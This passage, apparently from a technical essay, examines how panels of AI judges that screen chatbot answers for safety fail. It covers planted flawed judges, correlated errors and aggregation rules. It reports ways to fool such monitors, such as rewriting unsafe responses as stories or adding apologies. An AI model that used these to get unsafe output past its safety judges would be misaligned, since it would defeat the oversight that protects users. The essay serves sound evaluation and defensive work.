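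| Two rejections | 7.0 points: fail | 22.6 points, 0.3%: fail | 11.3 points, 0.2%: fail | −1.4 points, 0.4%: pass | Fail |

(Illustrative figures from the author's own calculations, not measurements. A negative loss means that accuracy rose.)

The majority vote handles the random judge but fails both limits with the inverted one. Its accuracy rises slightly with the safety-blind judge, so it would have passed that test if the scorecard had no false-safe column.

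Signed weights correct for the inverted judge by reversing its verdicts. With the safety-blind judge, they catch no more of the unsafe answers than the majority vote does, so their recovery on that measure is 0. Averaging over the three flaws would hide this failure, because the average accuracy loss is 0.6 points and the average false-safe rate is 2.96%, just inside the limit.

The two-rejection rule has the lowest false-safe rate for every flaw, but it rejects too many safe answers, even on the clean panel. A developer who looked only at the false-safe rate would choose this rule and miss that it rejects nearly a third of safe answers when a judge is inverted.

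These figures have no sampling error, but a real test would. With 600 unsafe answers, the 90% interval around a false-safe rate of 2.8% runs from about 1.7% to 3.9%, so the two passes for the random judge would become undecided. The developer could get a clearer result by adding two sound judges and using signed weights. With one planted judge among seven, the accuracy loss would be at most 0.6 points, and the highest false-safe rate would be 1.6%, for the safety-blind judge. The 90% interval around that rate would extend up to about 2.4%, so the aggregator would pass, provided the judges' errors were independent.

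## What a passed or failed test says about real panels

A planted judge has one flaw, which the tester chose, and its errors usually have nothing to do with those of the other judges. A real judge may be only slightly flawed, but it may fail on exactly the answers that the other judges also find hard. A panel could therefore pass a contamination test and still approve dangerous answers in use. (The calculations are the author's own except where a source is named.)

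In the five-judge vote, a completely safety-blind judge changes the verdict only when the four sound judges split two against two, which happens on 4.9% of unsafe answers. Suppose it is replaced by a judge that passes those answers but fails every other unsafe one. This judge misses about half as many unsafe answers as a sound judge does, so it looks like the best judge on the panel. Yet the panel still passes 5.2% of unsafe answers, the same as with the completely blind judge.

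Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only synthetic corruption, and they call a large test on naturally occurring failures the most important next step. Nobody seems to have run one yet, but several studies have measured the errors that judges on real panels make.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

The formula used earlier to discount correlated judges comes from the variance of an average. If N judges' errors are equally large and each pair has a correlation of c, the variance of their average is (1 + (N − 1)c)/N times the variance of a single judge. For n independent judges it would be 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of judges:

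n = N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

The effective number of judges is N when c is 0 and one when c is 1. For values in between, adding judges raises it toward 1/c but never past it.

| Source and benchmark | Average correlation | Five judges are worth | Nine judges are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues, HelpSteer 2 and HelpSteer 3 | 0.49 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Acharya and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 0.71 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
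| Kohli, MNLI | 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The first two rows probably overstate the problem. Acharya and colleagues correlated the judges' scores, but the formula requires the correlation between their errors. Two good judges will give similar scores because both recognise good answers. In a second calculation, they recorded whether each judge came close to the reference scores and correlated those records instead. The correlations were 0.45 to 0.53 on both HelpSteer 2 and UltraFeedback, so three judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

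Kohli measured correlated errors directly. Nine judges from seven developers classified 1,000 MNLI items, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the judges had the same error rates but erred independently. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

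Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli chose a third of the items from those that people disagreed about most. But differences in difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 13.5% with a finer measure. The effective number was also about two on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers and the correct choice is less open to dispute.

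Choosing judges from different developers reduced the correlation between them only slightly. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made them slightly more alike.

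None of Kohli's nine judges resembled an inverted or random one. Each was right on 64% to 72% of MNLI items, while guessing among the three labels would be right about a third of the time. The panel's main weakness was that its fairly competent judges tended to be wrong on the same items, which a single planted judge doesn't reproduce.

### Why a small loss can be a bad sign

A contamination test uses the real verdicts of the judges that stay on the panel, so it includes the correlations among them. But those correlations can make the result look better than it is.

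Suppose that on 39% of items, all the sound judges give the same verdict, which is right 90% of the time. On the other items, they err independently, and each is right 90% of the time. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.39, as on Kohli's panel. The table compares this panel with one whose sound judges always err independently, when a safety-blind judge replaces one of the five members of each.

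| Sound judges | False-safe rate, clean panel | With one safety-blind judge | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9% | 5.2% | 4.4 points |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 4.4% | 7.1% | 2.7 points |
| Identical | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |

The panel of identical judges has no loss, because the four remaining judges always outvote the planted one. It's also the least safe panel, with or without the planted judge. A tester who looked only at the loss would rank the three panels in the wrong order.

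Kohli suggests treating a panel's results with caution if its effective number of judges is less than half the actual number. A tester with labelled items can calculate the effective number before planting any flawed judges, and in Kohli's data the estimate stabilized at about 200 items. The correlation on unsafe items needs a separate calculation, since the judges may be more alike on those items than on the whole set.

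### Blindness that nobody planted

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, found a partly safety-blind judge on a panel of three well-known models. The judges scored 3,000 chatbot replies in scripted conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. Three of their criteria concerned safety: crisis handling (how the chatbot replies to users who may be in danger), boundary safety (whether it encourages emotional dependence) and advice safety (whether it gives advice a chatbot shouldn't). The table shows the share of relevant replies that each judge scored as failures. The last column compares Gemini's average score, on a scale from 0 to 5, with a psychologist's.

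| Criterion | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini minus psychologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis handling | 26.7% | 30.8% | 9.7% | +1.89 (about 11 replies) |
| Boundary safety | 28.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% | +0.49 (about 109 replies) |
| Advice safety | 4.1% | 15.3% | 1.5% | −0.04 (about 24 replies) |

In one conversation, a user was in immediate danger of self-harm. The chatbot replied warmly but didn't tell the user where to get help. Gemini gave this reply 5 out of 5 for crisis handling, and the average of the three judges was still above 3. A developer who saw only the average could not have told that one judge had missed the danger.

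Keeman and Keeman conclude that averaging judges is unsafe for this kind of assessment. Their evidence is strongest for crisis handling, but it comes from about 11 replies and a single psychologist, who also helped design the scoring system. On boundary safety, the three-judge average was within 0.1 points of the psychologist's. On advice safety, Gemini's scores were the closest to his. Keeman and Keeman argue that his medical background makes him too lenient about advice. They may be right, but the human ratings still don't support calling Gemini blind on that criterion.

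If the average of the other two judges' failure rates is right, Gemini missed about 66% of crisis-handling failures and 78% of boundary failures. A planted judge that ignores safety on two thirds of the safety slice would therefore be fairly realistic. But Gemini also scored replies about 0.7 points higher than the other judges did overall, and 0.99 points higher when Google's own model wrote them. A planted judge whose only flaw is safety-blindness would not show either tendency.

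The flaw can also affect the whole panel. Most of the 14 judges in *Beyond Consensus* caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback on student programs. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary by AICET, the research group at the National University of Singapore, describes them as almost always agreeing that an output looks fine. These judges missed mistakes in general rather than danger in particular, but the effect on a panel is the same.

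A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of invalid feedback. If each judge had independently caught 25%, a majority would have caught only about 4%, so the judges must often have caught the same mistakes. This correlation helped the vote, because when most judges miss most problems, a majority can reject an answer only if its flaw is obvious enough for many of them to notice.

Adding one more lenient judge to a panel that already passes about 80% of invalid feedback would change few verdicts, so the aggregator could easily pass a test that limits the loss from a planted judge. The tester would discover the panel's leniency only by comparing the clean panel's verdicts with human labels.

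Agreement between judges cannot replace labels. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had three recent models grade the harm done by AI agents on a seven-level scale. The judges agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement), and each matched a rule-based grader on at least 86% of cases. But the top level was for harmful actions that grew worse from one step to the next, and all three judges rated every such case two levels too low. These cases were too few to affect the overall agreement much.

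### Judges that get worse when the outputs change

Even an accurate test shows only how the panel performs on one set of outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared the verdicts of four specialised safety judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to adversarial prompts. Their accuracy varied with the model that wrote the responses, the form of the responses and the topic. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance, although earlier validation had found high agreement with people.

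That figure probably exaggerates how bad the judges are in ordinary use. The researchers labelled only responses that another AI judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. People rated 1,437 of these responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. (The paper's percentages for the two groups appear to be swapped.) The set therefore contains many harmless responses that one judge had already misclassified, so it's not surprising that other judges misclassified them too. The set also can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

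*Know Thy Judge* isolated the effect of style by having a model rewrite responses as bullet points, news reports or stories while keeping their meaning. New human labels agreed with the old ones at least 99% of the time. When responses were rewritten as stories, one judge passed 36% of the unsafe ones, up from 12%. Two of the other three judges also passed more, while the fourth passed slightly fewer. The test had only 50 unsafe responses, so the largest increase was 12 responses. Still, three judges got worse at once, which is more serious for a panel than one judge getting worse alone.

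In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judges which of two responses was safer. The judges agreed with people on 62% to 71% of pairs overall and on fewer than 60% of those about self-harm. In one experiment, the two responses were the same except that one began with an apology, so the right answer was a tie. One judge preferred the apologetic version almost every time, and eight others favored it by at least 39 percentage points. The effect was much smaller when the responses came from different models. In that case, adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 points.

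Juries of these judges did better, particularly a jury of three that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose for their accuracy and opposing biases. But apologies and the order of the responses still influenced that jury's verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also chose the three jurors using the same tests on which they compared the juries, so the advantage might be smaller on new data.

A tester can check for this kind of change by rewriting part of the safety slice in other styles and collecting responses from models that weren't in the original test. If the clean panel's false-safe rate rises on these items, the original pass doesn't apply to them, regardless of how the planted judges behave.

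### Making the planted failures more realistic

A better-designed test can partly answer the objection that planted flaws are crude and independent of the other judges' errors. The tester can make the flaw milder and have the planted judge fail on items that the other judges also find difficult.

The tester can use the stored verdicts to sort the unsafe answers by how many sound judges passed them, then make the planted judge blind to the hardest ones first. Suppose the judge ignores safety on 10% of unsafe answers and is sound on the rest. If the tester picks that 10% at random, the five-judge vote passes 1.3% of unsafe answers. If the tester picks the hardest 10%, the vote passes 5.2%, the same as if the judge ignored safety on every answer. If a real judge is blind to 10% of unsafe answers, tends to miss the harder ones, and is sound on the rest, the pass rate should fall between these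 two figures. If it is blind only to answers that all four sound judges reject, the panel passes about 0.9% of unsafe answers, the same as the clean panel.

Several planted judges can also share a failure. Suppose three of the five judges each ignore safety on half of the unsafe answers. The panel passes 25% of unsafe answers if the tester picks a separate half for each judge, and 50% if all three ignore safety on the same half. Each judge is equally flawed in both cases, so a tester who reports only how flawed each judge is would leave out the main reason for the difference.

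These changes still produce only failures that the tester thought of. A developer who repeatedly tests and adjusts an aggregator until it passes may also tune it to detect the planted judges rather than to cope with bad judges in general. For example, an aggregator could learn to drop any judge that correlates negatively with the rest. It would pass every test with an inverted judge but do nothing about a judge like Gemini in the crisis-handling example, which agreed with the others often enough to look normal.

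Too many planted failures can also distort a model that learns from them. When Keeman and Keeman trained their own judge, they tripled the number of training examples with a failure. Most failures concerned advice or boundaries, so the training data contained about twice the real share of those failures. The model then scored both criteria too harshly and got worse at ranking replies. Its ranking recovered when they repeated only the rarer kinds of failure. Similarly, an aggregator trained on a far larger share of bad judges than real panels contain could discount judges too heavily.

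The best protection is to keep some flaws hidden from the developer until the final test. The developer could tune the aggregator with inverted and random judges, while someone else prepares a final test with a judge that is blind to only one type of danger or lenient only towards one model's answers. The final test also needs new items. Each time the developer changes the aggregator after seeing a result, the flaws in that test become part of the practice set, and the next final test needs new flaws.

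Keeping flaws back makes a pass more convincing, but a failure is easier to interpret than a pass whether or not flaws were kept back. If the aggregator fails with a realistic share of mildly flawed judges, the developer knows at least one condition in which it can't be trusted. A failure under extreme conditions, such as three inverted judges out of five, may not be worth fixing.

### Repairs for inverted and random judges

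If the damage comes from an inverted judge, the first thing to check for is a reversed scale or a parsing error, because fixing either avoids the need for a new aggregator. The main statistical remedy is signed weights, which Parisi and colleagues' method assigns without labels. In their simulations, the method worked well with classifiers that had been made malicious. But it requires most of the judges to be sound, and the studies of real panels described here don't include a judge that was inverted throughout, so there is little evidence that the remedy works in practice.

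Excluding the judge is simpler, and Kohli's results suggest that it may reduce accuracy less than calculations that assume independent judges imply. Removing any one of six judges from the nine-judge panel made the majority vote more accurate on MNLI. The largest gain was 1.3 points, from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges. But Kohli used labels to find these gains, and a developer without labels could easily remove one of the other three judges, which the panel needed.

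The remedy for random judges is to weight each judge by how informative it is. Ahn's AGORA lost almost no accuracy when random judges joined the panel. The gains are much smaller on real panels, where the judges' errors are correlated rather than random. Kohli found that the standard weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. A method that chose weights to offset the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on another dataset. Weighting is therefore worth trying if a panel fails with random judges, but it probably won't do much for a panel without planted judges.

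### Repairs for safety-blindness

If one safety-blind judge causes the damage, changing the overall weight given to that judge is unlikely to help, because it can be the most accurate judge on everything else. Developers can instead separate safety from quality, make it easier to reject an answer, or choose different judges for different criteria.

#### A separate safety verdict

If safety gets a separate verdict, an answer has to pass both a safety check and a quality check, so a high score for clarity can no longer compensate for a low one for safety. An aggregator for the safety verdict can also detect a safety-blind judge, because a judge that ignores safety is nearly useless for that verdict.

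Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant recommend asking judges narrower questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation, but they don't test the idea. Keeman and Keeman provide some evidence for it. Their judges agreed on 93% of 3,000 items when asked whether a user was in crisis, yes or no, even though they disagreed widely about how well the chatbot had responded. Keeman and Keeman consider this crisis flag ready for deciding which conversations a person should read. They point out that it errs on the side of caution, since the three judges together flagged seven conversations that the psychologist did not. But the judges also missed three of the roughly 12 that he did flag. The question also doesn't cover whether the chatbot's reply was safe, so the flag can replace only part of a safety verdict.

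#### A minority veto

The two-rejection rule for five judges is a minority veto, which makes a lenient panel stricter but causes more false alarms. The table shows this tradeoff for a five-judge panel that has one safety-blind judge and checks 100,000 answers a day, 3% of which are unsafe.

| Rejections needed | Unsafe answers passed per day | Safe answers rejected per day |
|---|---|---|
| Three (majority vote) | 157 | 595 |
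| Two | 11 | 6,500 |
| One | Fewer than 1 | 36,500 |

(Own calculations. The sound judges are right 90% of the time, and the blind judge is right on 95% of safe answers.)

Lowering the threshold from three rejections to two catches 146 more unsafe answers a day but also rejects about 5,900 more safe ones, or about 40 false alarms for each extra unsafe answer caught. That could be acceptable if the chatbot simply writes another answer after a rejection, but it would be a lot of work if a person had to read every rejected answer. The AICET summary suggests treating an answer as suspect when a few judges object, which leaves room for a second check before rejecting it.

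In *Beyond Consensus*, the four-vote veto had a largest error of 2.8 points in estimating a model's share of valid feedback, compared with 14.8 for the majority vote, but its real advantage is smaller than this 12-point gap. About 10% of the judges' outputs were missing or malformed, and repairing most of them reduced the majority vote's largest error to 4.8 points without changing the rule. The researchers also chose the four-vote threshold using the same human labels they used to measure the error.

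A panel can estimate the share of valid outputs accurately and still miss most of the invalid ones. The veto passed 95.5% of valid feedback but caught only 30.9% of invalid feedback. In a batch of 1,000 items with 75 invalid ones, it would catch 23 invalid items, miss 52, and reject 42 valid ones, so nearly two thirds of the rejected items would be valid. Its estimate of the valid share would still be only one percentage point too high, because the wrong rejections nearly cancel out the misses.

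For benchmarks that need only the overall share, *Beyond Consensus* offers a better repair. It models the share of outputs that a judge calls valid as

P = g·t + (1 − g)(1 − r)

where g is the true share of valid outputs, t is the share of valid outputs that the judge passes, and r is the share of invalid outputs that it rejects. A judge with t = 0.96 and r = 0.25 would call 94.4% of outputs valid when the true share was 92.5%. Knowing t and r, a developer can work backwards from 94.4% to 92.5%. The correction is sensitive for such a lenient judge, since an error of one point in P becomes an error of nearly five points in g. The researchers therefore fitted the rates of all 14 judges together, using human labels for five models, and reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. This can't identify which outputs are invalid, so it's no help to a panel that approves individual answers.

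#### Different judges for different criteria

Keeman and Keeman kept all three judges but weighted them differently on each criterion, based on the psychologist's ratings. For crisis handling, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude each received 45% and Gemini 10%. For empathy, Claude received 60% because the other two were more likely to score flattery as understanding. The average error on crisis handling fell from 0.74 points with equal weights to 0.52 with the new ones. Some improvement was almost guaranteed because the psychologist's ratings had guided the weights, and the result again depends on very few crisis replies.

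The method also inherits the expert's blind spots. Keeman and Keeman dealt with this by departing from the psychologist's judgment on advice and boundaries, where they thought he was too lenient. That may have been safer, but it made their own judgment part of the standard. Using several experts would show where such choices are contentious, and the researchers say a study with more than one rater is under way. A developer who adopts criterion-specific weights should set them on one group of expert-labelled answers and rerun the contamination test on another. The rerun should make one of the highly weighted judges blind, because a panel that relies on two judges for 90% of its crisis-handling score has little protection if either fails.
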